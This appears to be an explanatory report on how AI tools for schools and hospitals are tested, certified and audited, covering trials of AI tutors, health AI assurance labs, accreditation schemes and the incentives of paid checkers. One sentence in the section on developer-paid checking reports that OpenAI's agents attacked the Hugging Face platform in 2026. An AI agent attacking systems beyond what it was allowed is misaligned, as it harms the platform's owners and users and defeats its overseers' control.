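A supplier that reported only practice scores could truthfully have advertised both versions as large successes. Asking the pupils wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because those who used AI overrated what they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The guarded version also deserves less praise than it often gets. Its hints prevented the harm, but despite a large rise in practice scores, pupils learned no more than they would have from their books.

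The experiment covered one school, one subject and a model that is now old, and pupils sat each exam straight after practising. Contractor and Reyes' own experiment had the opposite result. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool. That group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test that day and 0.21 higher a week later, when they also wrote better essays unaided.

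The chatbot had no guardrails, so a ban on answers isn't always necessary. But these students earned money based on their performance, had a fixed amount of time, and mostly asked the chatbot to explain things. Those who had it do the work for them lost their advantage within a week. That comparison is weak evidence, because the group was only 9% of AI users, probably about seven people, and they chose to use it that way. A 14-year-old who wants to finish the homework may be more like those seven than the rest.

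The newer trials of guarded tutors are encouraging. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* describes a university physics course in which students learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than from active teaching in class. In the trial of Google's model on Eedi, where human tutors approved the model's messages, pupils later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils taught by human tutors alone. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* warns that this gives only a partial view of longer-term learning. The human tutors may also have used ideas from the model in their own sessions, which would make the difference look smaller than it was.

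An independent tester would randomly assign pupils to the AI tutor or their usual lessons, then give both groups a supervised exam without AI, immediately and again some weeks later. It would write the questions itself and keep them from the supplier. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss as large as Bastani and colleagues found, it would need over 400 pupils in each group. If it assigned whole classes of 25 instead of individual pupils, and scores within a class had a correlation of 0.1, it would need about three and a half times as many. Between trials, it would have to rely on scripted tests, as with health chatbots.

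### Oak's automatic marker

Oak National Academy, the public body behind the lesson planner Aila, produces far more lessons than teachers could review. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2025) describes how Oak built a language-model program to evaluate them. The program scores each lesson against quality criteria that Oak drew from its own curriculum principles. Staff compare its scores with an expert teacher's and adjust the program to bring the two closer.

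The main example is the difficulty of multiple-choice quizzes. A question asking for the capital of France is useless if the wrong options are a fruit and a river, because a pupil can answer it correctly without knowing the capital.

A high rate of agreement with the expert can mislead. Suppose the expert approves 80 of 100 quizzes. A program that approved all 100 would agree with the expert 80% of the time and never catch a bad quiz. Statisticians therefore use measures such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and would give this program a score of zero. A buyer should ask for the program's kappa and the number of bad lessons it missed.

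Oak's marker is useful to Oak, but it isn't an independent check, because Oak makes the planner, wrote the criteria, built the marker and gains if the marks go up. The marker and the planner are both language models, so they may overlook the same errors. The marker also grades plans rather than what pupils learn from them. The outside evaluators who ran Aila's trial used their own panel to judge the materials. The marker could become a similarly independent check if teachers with no link to Oak graded a fresh sample in each subject whenever Oak changed the program, and published how often they disagreed with the marker.

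### Benchmarks and testbeds in England

In August 2026 the Department for Education awarded a consultancy a £300,000 contract to write national standards for how teachers should use AI and other technology safely and effectively (Tes, *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks*, 2026). These benchmarks won't test any products.

The EdTech Testbed comes closer to testing, because it tries products in real schools. For the pilot, the Department for Education's *Expression of Interest* asked companies to nominate their own tools and summarise the evidence for them. The expanded programme is due to run from financial year 2026–27 to 2029–30. The department's notice to suppliers describes hiring a research organisation to evaluate the tools, including new AI ones, and lists the aims as reducing workload, improving outcomes and supporting inclusion.

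The Testbed provides outside evaluators and real classrooms, which the tutors' makers can't supply themselves, and its four years are long enough to see slow effects. But it aims to find out whether products work, and a tool can save teachers time while mishandling one distressed pupil in a thousand. If companies continue to volunteer, those with most to fear from a test will stay away. DfE could fix the first weakness cheaply by running the step-by-step and distress tests on every product that enters the Testbed.

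Ministers have also considered appointing people to check the evidence behind education technology, so that schools can see which products have the most impact. FE Week's *Ministers plan to appoint edtech evidence checkers* describes this as an early-stage plan within a teacher training package worth up to £5 million. The checkers would help schools interpret suppliers' claims, but they would still need someone to have run a proper trial.

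### Testing before the contract

No American federal agency checks classroom AI, but school districts sign contracts for it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, proposes using those contracts to protect students in its memo *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026). The memo argues that states and the federal education department already have the authority they need, but that many districts lack the capacity to evaluate a seller's claims or negotiate protective contracts.

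The memo recommends six steps:

- States set common rules for buying AI for schools.
- High-risk systems undergo an *algorithmic impact assessment*, a review of whom the software could harm and how.
- Schools don't use predictive policing and similar tools, or use them only within strict limits.
- Districts monitor performance after purchase and respond to incidents.
- Each state sets up a programme to give districts technical help and hold suppliers to account.
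- Superintendents and senior administrators get training.

A security camera system at a school in Baltimore County mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. A buyer could have tested for this kind of error by showing the system a few thousand harmless objects before signing the contract.

Discrimination is a central concern because software trained on biased records can produce unequal results that break civil rights law. A tool trained on past suspensions, for example, may learn which children schools used to punish. This is a good reason to require bias tests before signing a contract. For a marking tool, a tester could copy several hundred essays, changing only the pupil's name or a few features of dialect, and compare the marks for the two versions. For distress detection, the tester could compare false alarm rates between groups of pupils. These tests don't require access to the supplier's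 code, and a state could run them once for all its districts.

Schools have less buying power when they depend on the seller. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Google told districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features, and that 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate. Testing before purchase also misses features that the supplier adds later, unless the contract requires retesting, and it doesn't cover the chatbots that pupils use on their own phones.

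### Microsoft's commitments

Microsoft and Anthropic have accepted some terms that districts can enforce. The American Federation of Teachers, the country's second-largest teachers' union, wrote ten principles that a district can add to its existing contract. Microsoft agreed to them in September 2026, and Anthropic has since done the same. The terms ban using pupils' or teachers' data to train AI models, as well as companion-style chatbots designed to foster emotional attachment. A company must report a data breach within 72 hours. If it breaks the terms, a district can end the contract and seek damages.

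On 2 December Microsoft followed this with a guide for parents on how schools use its AI and what controls teachers have. Justin Spelhaug, who oversees Microsoft's work with schools, told Keierleber that companies have a special responsibility until lawmakers act. About two dozen districts had expressed interest in the contract terms.

Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium on classroom AI, called the standards "a giant nothingburger" that did not address parents' worries about well-being and learning. New York had already suspended pupils' use of AI tools in elementary and middle schools for a year. Amelia Vance, a pupil-privacy lawyer, pointed out that industry had led such efforts before.

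Clancy's criticism is fair about learning, since nothing in the published principles commits Microsoft to showing that pupils learn at least as much. It is too harsh on the rest. A right to damages is worth more than a supplier's table of its own compliance, and the ban on companion-style chatbots concerns well-being directly. But a district can enforce the ban only if it can tell when the company has broken it, and the word "designed" leaves room for argument about intentions. A district could solve much of this problem by adding terms that require a test account for an outside tester, pass marks for the scripted conversations, and a repeat of the tests whenever the underlying model changes.

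## Which certification schemes exist, and what do they certify?

Few schools or small hospitals can run such tests themselves, so many look for a seal from an organisation that has. *Certification* is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a set standard. *Accreditation* is formal recognition, after outside review, that an organisation meets set standards. The two can look similar on a supplier's website.

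A laboratory would certify a sepsis alert by running one version of it on patients' records and reporting how many cases it caught. A reviewer would accredit the hospital by checking that somebody is in charge of the alert, that staff tested it before switching it on, and that they still measure its performance. Accreditation doesn't guarantee that the alert is good, and even a good alert can give nurses far too many false alarms if the hospital sets the threshold badly.

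EU notified bodies and the FDA assess products. Most of the voluntary schemes introduced in American health care since 2024 certify organisations instead, partly because the biggest attempt to test products failed.

### A national network of laboratories

In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published online in *JAMA* in December 2023, Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024) proposed *assurance labs*, independent laboratories that would test health AI for developers and hospitals. They argued that there was plenty of guidance on evaluating medical AI, but that the United States had no public mechanism for applying it to actual models. A lab could measure a model's accuracy and bias for one use, break the results down by patient group, or simulate what would happen on a ward with a limited number of nurses to answer the alerts.

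Several of the nine authors helped run the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which clinicians started in 2021. It became a non-profit in March 2024 under Brian Anderson, a former family doctor. Two authors who were federal officials, Troy Tazbaz of the FDA and Micky Tripathi, then the government's coordinator for health IT, took non-voting seats on CHAI's board. Another author who helped run it was Suchi Saria, whose company, Bayesian Health, sells a sepsis monitor, the kind of product a lab would test.

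The *JAMA* paper had suggested starting with a few labs that tried different approaches, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. Anderson was soon promising about 30 labs within the year and a public registry of report cards, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reported. The labs would be at member institutions such as Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford (Duke University's *Formation of Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) as a Nonprofit* names all three). CHAI planned to certify the labs and to check that each had complete and diverse patient data, staff able to evaluate a maker's claims, and a way to protect the maker's intellectual property.

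CHAI's membership was the plan's weak point. It included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, along with hospital systems that develop a good deal of AI themselves. In May 2024 the Republican congresswoman Mariannette Miller-Meeks saw "clear signs of attempt at regulatory capture", according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. The venture capital firm a16z argued that large companies would gain control over which start-ups reached the market. CHAI said that its biggest members would not judge their smaller competitors. But even an article on the Mayo Clinic's technology site, *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, called labs run by large AI developers "not an ideal situation for ethical reasons". Tazbaz and Tripathi left the board in July 2024.

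### The missing customer

That October, about 80 people from member organisations met in Las Vegas to settle how the labs would work. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* reports that the discussion stalled over who the customer was.

The easiest case was a developer who wanted a test before applying to the FDA and would pay for it. Many models never go to the FDA, though, and it was unclear why a university hospital would send a lab a model it had trained on its own patients for its own use. The other promising customer was a hospital about to buy a product. Some thought the hospital should pay, since it already bears the cost of trying products out. If the seller paid, it would add the cost to the price and might expect a pass in return. But rural hospitals, which most needed the results, could hardly afford to pay.

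The range of products was another difficulty. One participant compared it to the difference between a microwave, a boat and an airplane. A lab that specialized in one kind of imaging software might not find enough work to survive, but a lab that accepted every kind of product might not be able to test any of them in depth. Companies and hospitals also worried about their intellectual property if a competitor owned the lab.

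Relations with the government were also unclear. In September, Andrea Palm, a senior health official, announced that the Biden administration would launch a national network of labs. Anderson said at the time that he didn't know what the announcement meant.

### BeeKeeperAI, and the turn to monitoring

CHAI gave up the labs in early 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Anderson says a series of conversations changed his mind. In one, a very well-funded hospital told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He concluded that hospitals needed more help monitoring the AI they already had than choosing what to buy.

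CHAI announced no change for months, then in May 2025 certified its first testing service, which closely resembled an assurance lab. The provider, BeeKeeperAI, runs a secure platform called EscrowAI, where a developer can test a model on patient records without handing over its code and without the hospital giving away its data. The Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, and Morehouse School of Medicine, in Atlanta, prepared de-identified records of patients with chronic heart failure. A developer would choose the data its model needed, and BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, thought testing a simple model could take a week. The price would depend on how much data the model used, for how long, and how complex the model was.

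This did test accuracy on outside patients, but the arrangement had several gaps. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that the developer paid and could decide whether to publish the result, so there was no guarantee of a public report card. The service couldn't test a model on a buyer's own patients. Mount Sinai, which supplied half the data, was an investor in BeeKeeperAI. When the service opened, no developer had a model in testing or waiting for a test. Blum said that some start-ups weren't as ready as they claimed, while others had begun selling and another validation "could create waves for them".

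In June CHAI added four companies, among them Signal1 and Ferrum, whose software helps hospitals keep track of their AI. Anderson told members that month that the labs were "not dead" and later described the change as one of naming. The change went beyond naming, because helping a hospital supervise its AI tools is different from testing them independently. In February 2026 CHAI asked its partner companies to stop describing themselves as certified by CHAI, so buyers who had relied on that label for a few months no longer could.

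### The attack of October 2025

In October 2025, Jim O'Neill, then the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, attacked CHAI in the *Washington Examiner*. HealthExec's *High-level healthcare AI kerfuffle* (2025) quotes them asking readers to imagine a government that "put Boeing in charge of airline safety". They objected that Biden appointees had sat on CHAI's board while the health department was planning outside audits for which CHAI was a leading candidate. They also refused to make taxpayers fund assurance labs. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called CHAI a "cartel". O'Neill told Politico that start-ups might feel they had to join to compete, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*.

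The Boeing comparison overstates the power of CHAI, a voluntary body that could not keep any product off the market. O'Neill's point about start-ups is stronger, because if enough hospitals had asked for a CHAI lab's approval, a small company would have needed that approval even if the law did not require it.

Microsoft and Amazon, both founding members, left soon afterwards, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, gave up his board seat. Anderson says that no hospital or clinic left and that several joined.

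### Demand, conflicts or politics?

Anderson blames weak demand, saying CHAI wrongly assumed that doctors and nurses most wanted testing before purchase. BeeKeeperAI's empty queue fits this account. So does Blum's remark, because a company already selling its product has little to gain from another test and something to lose. But Anderson has reason to prefer this account, since it presents CHAI's retreat as a response to its members. An executive who worked closely with CHAI told Fierce Healthcare that the organization had rushed to define projects before its members agreed on what mattered most.

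Weak demand for the tests doesn't show that they were unnecessary. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model before outside tests exposed its weakness. Hospitals could buy AI and developers could sell it without a lab's test result, and no regulator or insurer asked to see one.

Conflicts of interest probably put off some customers, as the worries about intellectual property suggest. The conflicts can't have had much other effect, because CHAI dropped the network before certifying any labs.

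The October attack can't have ended the labs either, since Anderson had abandoned them about nine months earlier. Politics may have had a slower effect. Days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a plan that raised the possibility of new rules to support outside validation. Rules or public money could have created the customers that the labs lacked, and Trump's victory made both unlikely. But some narrower labs carried on, which complicates my reading. The American Heart Association and the company Dandelion Health have been building a lab for heart models, and UMass Chan Medical School's *For Companies* offers validation at a publicly funded lab in Massachusetts.

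### What American hospitals can earn

The Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredits American hospitals, partnered with CHAI in June 2025. Joint Commission (2025) said the partnership would bring good AI practice to more than 80% of the country's health care organisations. A year later, the Joint Commission launched a certification called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, which is voluntary and does not certify products. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists its five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring of safety and performance, and transparency with training. Reviewers may ask for a written policy on permitted and prohibited uses, or a plan to find and reduce bias, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026).

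Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. Joel Klein, its chief digital officer, described the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The reviewer picked an AI tool from the network's inventory and asked for everything related to it, including the contract, the data staff had used to evaluate it and their risk assessment. The reviewer then asked the tool's users whether they followed it without question, ignored it or found it got in their way.

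This method, which the Joint Commission calls a *tracer*, is harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but it checks only a sample. If a hospital runs 100 AI tools and has never evaluated five of them, a reviewer who traces three tools at random will miss all five about 86% of the time.

URAC, another American accreditor, launched its health AI scheme in 2025, with separate standards for developers and users. It made its first three awards in August 2026, none of them to a hospital. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) describes the winners: Guidehealth, which runs platforms for managing patients' care; SandsRx, a specialty pharmacy; and RediMinds, which supplies AI for settling disputes through an independent process. The review led RediMinds to write rules on staff use of unapproved AI and on what data staff may type into public chatbots.

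URAC's accreditation covers process and governance, and its website states that it doesn't certify "AI system safety/effectiveness". This limit matters most when URAC accredits a developer, because a buyer could easily mistake the accreditation for approval of the developer's products.

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the radiologists' professional body, has run a recognition scheme called ARCH-AI since 2024. To be recognised, a radiology department must have an AI governance group with at least a clinical champion and a technical lead, keep an inventory of its models, and have local experts assess each model on local data before long-term use. In its *Site Attestation Information*, ACR also asks sites to declare any models they built themselves that have not gone through FDA clearance. The site attests to all this itself and gets a badge for its waiting room. ACR's *ARCH-AI* page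 lists 20 organisations, most of them large or academic, and the first foreign sites joined in 2026.

ACR announced a stricter accreditation programme on 1 December 2026, but nobody holds this accreditation yet. Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026) reports that ten pilot sites will start in early 2027. The programme will assess governance, security, technical integration, staff training, local acceptance testing and continuous monitoring, and will include some AI that the FDA doesn't regulate.

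### Checking that somebody else did the test

At most, these reviewers check that the hospital has run a model on patients' records and counted its mistakes. None of them does this testing itself. For some risks, checking the hospital's testing is the right approach. Epic's second sepsis model needed different alert thresholds in different health systems, so one laboratory's figure would have been wrong for some of them. A scheme that requires every hospital to test locally could catch such differences, provided the hospital acts on what it finds.

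Small hospitals gain least, because they have few people able to do the testing. ACR does offer some help with measurement. Its calculator predicts how a product will perform given how common a disease is among a practice's own patients. Its Assess-AI registry lets departments track a model's performance after installation and compare it with other sites. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were joining. ACR also helped found a consortium in which radiologists grade report-writing models on images the developers haven't seen. This is the part of ACR's work closest to what the assurance labs were meant to do, though it doesn't lead to a seal.

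### Seals for school software

Schools have more seals to choose from than hospitals do, and most of these seals cover products. Digital Promise, an American education non-profit, awards one called Responsibly Designed AI. The supplier submits evidence that it tells users where the product uses AI, works to limit bias, protects data and lets people overrule the software, and assessors review the submission. This is an outside check of documents, so an assessor could approve an AI tutor without testing whether it gives students the answer when they ask repeatedly.

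1EdTech, a membership body for schools and suppliers, does run the software it certifies. Its best-known certificates cover whether a product exchanges information, such as class lists, correctly with a school's other systems, so they don't show whether an AI tutor would notice a pupil's distress.

Other badges refer to the four levels of evidence in the Every Student Succeeds Act, the American schools law of 2015. The top level requires a well-run randomised trial. The fourth requires only a research-backed reason to expect the product to work, and some effort to study its effects. A supplier at the fourth level can therefore truthfully advertise that its product meets the law's evidence standards before anyone has measured what pupils learn from it.

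The weakest marks are promises made by the companies themselves. In 2014 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, began running the Student Privacy Pledge, which companies could sign. It removed Illuminate Education from the list of signatories in 2022, after a breach exposed the records of hundreds of thousands of New York pupils, and retired the pledge in 2025.

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, tests chatbots itself and publishes a rating whether or not the company wants one. It gave Khanmigo four stars out of five in 2023, and in 2025 it rated Google's Gemini for children and teenagers high risk. Some of Khanmigo's features now use Gemini models. Neither rating shows how safe those features are, because the first predates the change of model and the second covers a different application. Common Sense Media has also partnered with OpenAI since 2024, so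 a school might want a second opinion on chatbots made by OpenAI or its rivals.

England has no equivalent seal, but its education department is consulting on a certification scheme for classroom AI. It would be the first such scheme in England run by a government department, and its value will depend on whether assessors use the products or only read about them.

### Reading the marks

A hospital or school should ask which version of the product the awarding body saw, and when. If the certificate is for an organisation, it should ask whether that organisation supplies the tool or only uses it. A supplier's good record-keeping is useful because it makes it more likely that someone will notice and report a fault, but a hospital in Ohio learns little about a tool from the fact that a certified network in New Jersey uses it.

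| Mark | How the awarding body decides | Does it test accuracy? | What a buyer may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission certificate | Reviewer traces selected tools and interviews staff | No | The hospital had a working system for supervising AI at the time |
| URAC accreditation | Review of the organisation's rules and practice | No | The developer or user manages AI in an orderly way |
| ARCH-AI badge | The radiology department attests | No, but the site must have a process for doing so | The department says it follows good practice |
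| ACR accreditation | Outside assessment, from 2027 | No, but it will assess local testing | Nothing until the pilot reports |
| BeeKeeperAI validation | Runs the model on two medical schools' records | Yes | How the model did on those patients, if the developer shares the full result |
| Responsibly Designed AI | Assessors read the supplier's evidence | No | The supplier has thought about bias, privacy and human control |
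| 1EdTech interoperability certificate | Technical tests | No | The product will connect to the school's systems |
| Evidence level under the schools law | Depends on the studies offered | Top level: measures learning | At the top level, one version helped some pupils; at the fourth, only that it might |
| Common Sense Media rating | Its own staff try the product | Partly, by sampling replies | How that version behaved with those testers |

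## Who should choose and pay the checker?

Most of the organisations behind these seals charge the hospitals, schools or suppliers they assess. An assessor who may lose a customer by failing it has a reason to be lenient. The strength of that incentive depends on what the assessor could lose by being honest and on what happens to dishonest assessors.

### When a false pass pays

Suppose a company hires a laboratory to test its triage chatbot, and the laboratory finds that the chatbot tells some people with severe asthma to wait until the next day. The company will probably hire a different laboratory next time if this one reports the problem, so the laboratory has a financial reason to pass the chatbot despite the risk of being found out.

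Let R be the future fees the laboratory would lose by failing the product, p the chance that somebody exposes a false pass, and L what exposure would cost the laboratory in damages, lost clients and perhaps its licence. Passing the bad product pays when

R > p × L.

Say the company needs a retest every year for four years as its software changes, at £50,000 each, so R is £200,000. If p is 5% and L is £1 million, the expected loss is £50,000, and the laboratory is £150,000 better off on average if it lies. The incentive to lie is stronger with AI than with a product that needs testing once, because every update brings another fee.

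| Arrangement | R | p × L | Does a false pass pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses its checker | £200,000 | £50,000 | Yes |
| The same, but p rises to 25% | £200,000 | £250,000 | No |
| The same, but L rises to £5 million | £200,000 | £250,000 | No |
| A public agency assigns checkers at random | £0 | £50,000 | No, unless the company offers a bribe above £50,000 |

Random assignment brings R down to zero because the company can no longer reward a pass with more work, but it doesn't make the checker careful. Suppose a proper test costs £30,000 and one product in ten is bad. A checker who writes "pass" without testing saves £30,000 and faces an expected loss of £5,000, a tenth of £50,000. Somebody therefore has to repeat some of the tests. A repeat test can reveal invented figures even when the product is good, so if outsiders repeated one test in five and exposure still cost £1 million,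 a checker who skipped the work would lose £200,000 on average.

Supporters of company-paid audits say that reputation makes L very large. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books and collapsed as a result. But Andersen approved the books even though it had the whole firm to lose, and a large L does little to deter the people signing if they think nobody will find out.

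### The experiment in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same arrangement. Since 1996, those likely to pollute heavily had hired private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. On paper, auditors needed recertification every two years, could serve the same plant for at most three years running, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, and a proper one at a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

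Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. Half the plants carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
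- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

At the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants were over the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

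Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report such a false reading. Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest people. This is also evidence against the view, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to several psychologists, that auditors closely involved with a client can't be impartial whatever the incentives.

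Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the comparison group about six months after the last audits. This result is less secure than the one on honesty, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping their readings cuts the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity supply as a punishment.

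The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat checks, a plant could quietly pay its assigned auditor for a good report, and if plants chose their own auditors, those known for leniency would still win the most customers.

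Repeat checks should be easier for AI than for factory emissions. Emissions change from day to day, but a second laboratory can run the same version of a sepsis alert on the same hidden records and should get exactly the same alerts. Chatbots vary their answers, so a second laboratory would have to compare rates over many conversations. Enforcement would be harder to copy. Truthful reports changed what factories did because a regulator was ready to act on them, and no regulator in England or the United States has a comparable power to withdraw an unsafe AI tutor.

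### The breast implants nobody examined

Europe's system for medical devices lets the manufacturer choose its notified body and pay it. The system's worst known failure involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with a cheaper silicone gel than the one it had declared. PIP's notified body was the German firm TÜV Rheinland. About 300,000 women had these implants, and about a quarter of the implants that surgeons later removed had ruptured, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case*. Health officials in several countries did not think the gel was toxic or raised the risk of breast cancer, according to Medical Xpress (2013), but more than 16,000 women had had their implants removed by then.

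TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP every year, and PIP's employees removed the evidence of the cheaper gel before each visit. The victims' lawyers said that TÜV Rheinland had never checked the implants, although it could have made surprise visits or tested samples. TÜV Rheinland's lawyers replied that this had never been its job. In 2017 the EU's highest court largely agreed. According to a summary by Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, the court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to inspect without notice, examine devices or read the maker's business records, but it had to act on any evidence that a device might break the rules.

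French courts then disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The country's highest court ruled against the firm in 2018. An appeal court in Versailles cleared it in January 2021, as TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* emphasises, but the appeal court in Paris found against it four months later. Criminal courts treated the firm as a victim of PIP's fraud and jailed PIP's founder for four years.

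Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland knowingly passed bad implants to keep a client. The PIP case is therefore weak evidence that fees corrupt checkers, and much stronger evidence that checkers miss fraud when they read documents on a date agreed in advance. A randomly chosen assessor following the same procedure would have missed the fraud too. Fees may still have played a part, because a certifier that does more than the law requires costs more and annoys its customers, while its rivals do the minimum.

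The European Commission responded in 2013 by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced inspections and check samples, and by tightening the rules on conflicts of interest, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies. An AI company could do what PIP did with its gel by submitting a careful, expensive model for testing and then running a cheaper one for its users. A checker could detect this by opening ordinary accounts, without telling the company, and running some of the test cases on the live product.

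### Four ways to pay

A government or a group of buyers can separate the checker from the developer in several ways, each with its own costs.

| Who pays and chooses | Independence | Cost | Speed | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hires a checker | Weak, since the checker can lose the client | Nothing for the state; the developer adds it to the price | Fast | Good, since developers can afford experts |
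| Buyers pool funds and hire one | Strong before they buy, weaker afterwards | Small for each buyer | Slower, because buyers have to agree on what to test | Depends on the staff they can hire |
| A levy on developers pays for randomly assigned checkers | Strong, if somebody repeats some tests | High, since it covers full tests and repeats | Years to pass the law, then fairly fast | Needs several competent checkers |
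| The regulator tests products itself | Strong towards companies, weaker towards its own government | Taxes or fees | Usually slow | Hard to recruit on public pay |

Developer-paid checking is already common because it needs no new law. It can also make a checker dependent on the developer for more than fees. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, the non-profit METR investigated. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and a model from the same family as the attackers. METR could hardly have done the work otherwise, but an evaluator that needs such support has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small, which makes this dependence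 more dangerous.

Buyers have a better reason to want the truth. If 200 hospitals shared a £150,000 test of a sepsis alert, each would pay £750, far less than a year of false alarms would cost in nurses' time. But each hospital is tempted to let the others pay, because it would benefit anyway once they published the result. Buyers' interest in the truth also weakens after the purchase, when a bad result would embarrass whoever signed the contract. They may also not ask for a test at all, as the collapse of the American assurance labs showed. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and now runs a non-profit that promotes AI audits, expects large business customers to start demanding them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). A large hospital group could demand an audit, but a village school couldn't.

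A levy solves the problem of buyers who wait for others to pay for testing, because every developer has to contribute. Suppose a country tests 60 high-risk products a year at £150,000 each and repeats one test in five, for a total of £10.8 million. A flat charge would be £180,000 per product, enough to stop a charity from offering a single reading app. A 2% levy on sales of £540 million would raise the same amount, and a charity that gave its app away would pay nothing. Assigning a new checker for every update would waste time, since each would have to learn the product from scratch. The agency could instead assign one checker for three years and bar the developer from ending the arrangement early, so that the checker's fees would not depend on its findings.

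A regulator with its own laboratory would have no fees to lose, but it would have other reasons for poor judgement. Regulators tend to be slow because the public blames them for harm from products they approved but seldom notices patients who suffered because a good product arrived late. A government eager to adopt AI may also push a regulator to approve products too fast.

All four designs depend on people who can do the testing, and there aren't many. Some people already do this work, but Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls it fragmented and largely ad hoc. CPA Practice Advisor's opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) goes a little too far in complaining that the state has ordered audits from a profession that doesn't exist. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, recommends public registers of checkers,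 regular tests of their competence, peer review and published disciplinary decisions. These measures would improve skill and also raise both p and L, since a registered checker could lose its registration.

I think the levy is worth its cost for products that can kill or that talk to unsupervised children. A checker hired by the developer is enough for a lesson planner whose drafts a teacher reads first, provided someone repeats a few of the tests.

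### Licensed checkers that compete

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose requiring developers to buy the services of a private regulator licensed by the government. The government would set the result it wants, license regulators that can show they achieve it, audit them, and withdraw licences from those that fail. Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark is at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

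Hadfield and Clark propose that the government decide how much risk is acceptable and that licensed firms, which can afford the engineers, design the tests. For example, the government might require a triage chatbot to send at least 99 in 100 people with severe asthma symptoms to emergency care. One firm might test this with simulated patients and another by sampling live conversations, and they would compete on price and method. Hadfield and Clark argue that officials can't translate laws into technical tests fast enough, and that industry standards bodies end up making choices about acceptable risk that belong to elected governments.

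Developers can still choose the licensed firm that is easiest to pass. In the example above, with R at £200,000 and L at £1 million, the government would have to catch more than one false pass in five to make honesty more profitable. It would need its own testers to do that, and Hadfield and Clark's case rests on governments lacking such skill. The scheme could still work, because repeating a fifth of the tests takes far fewer experts than running all of them. A government could also assign licensed firms to developers at random, which would stop developers from choosing lenient firms but keep the competition over methods.

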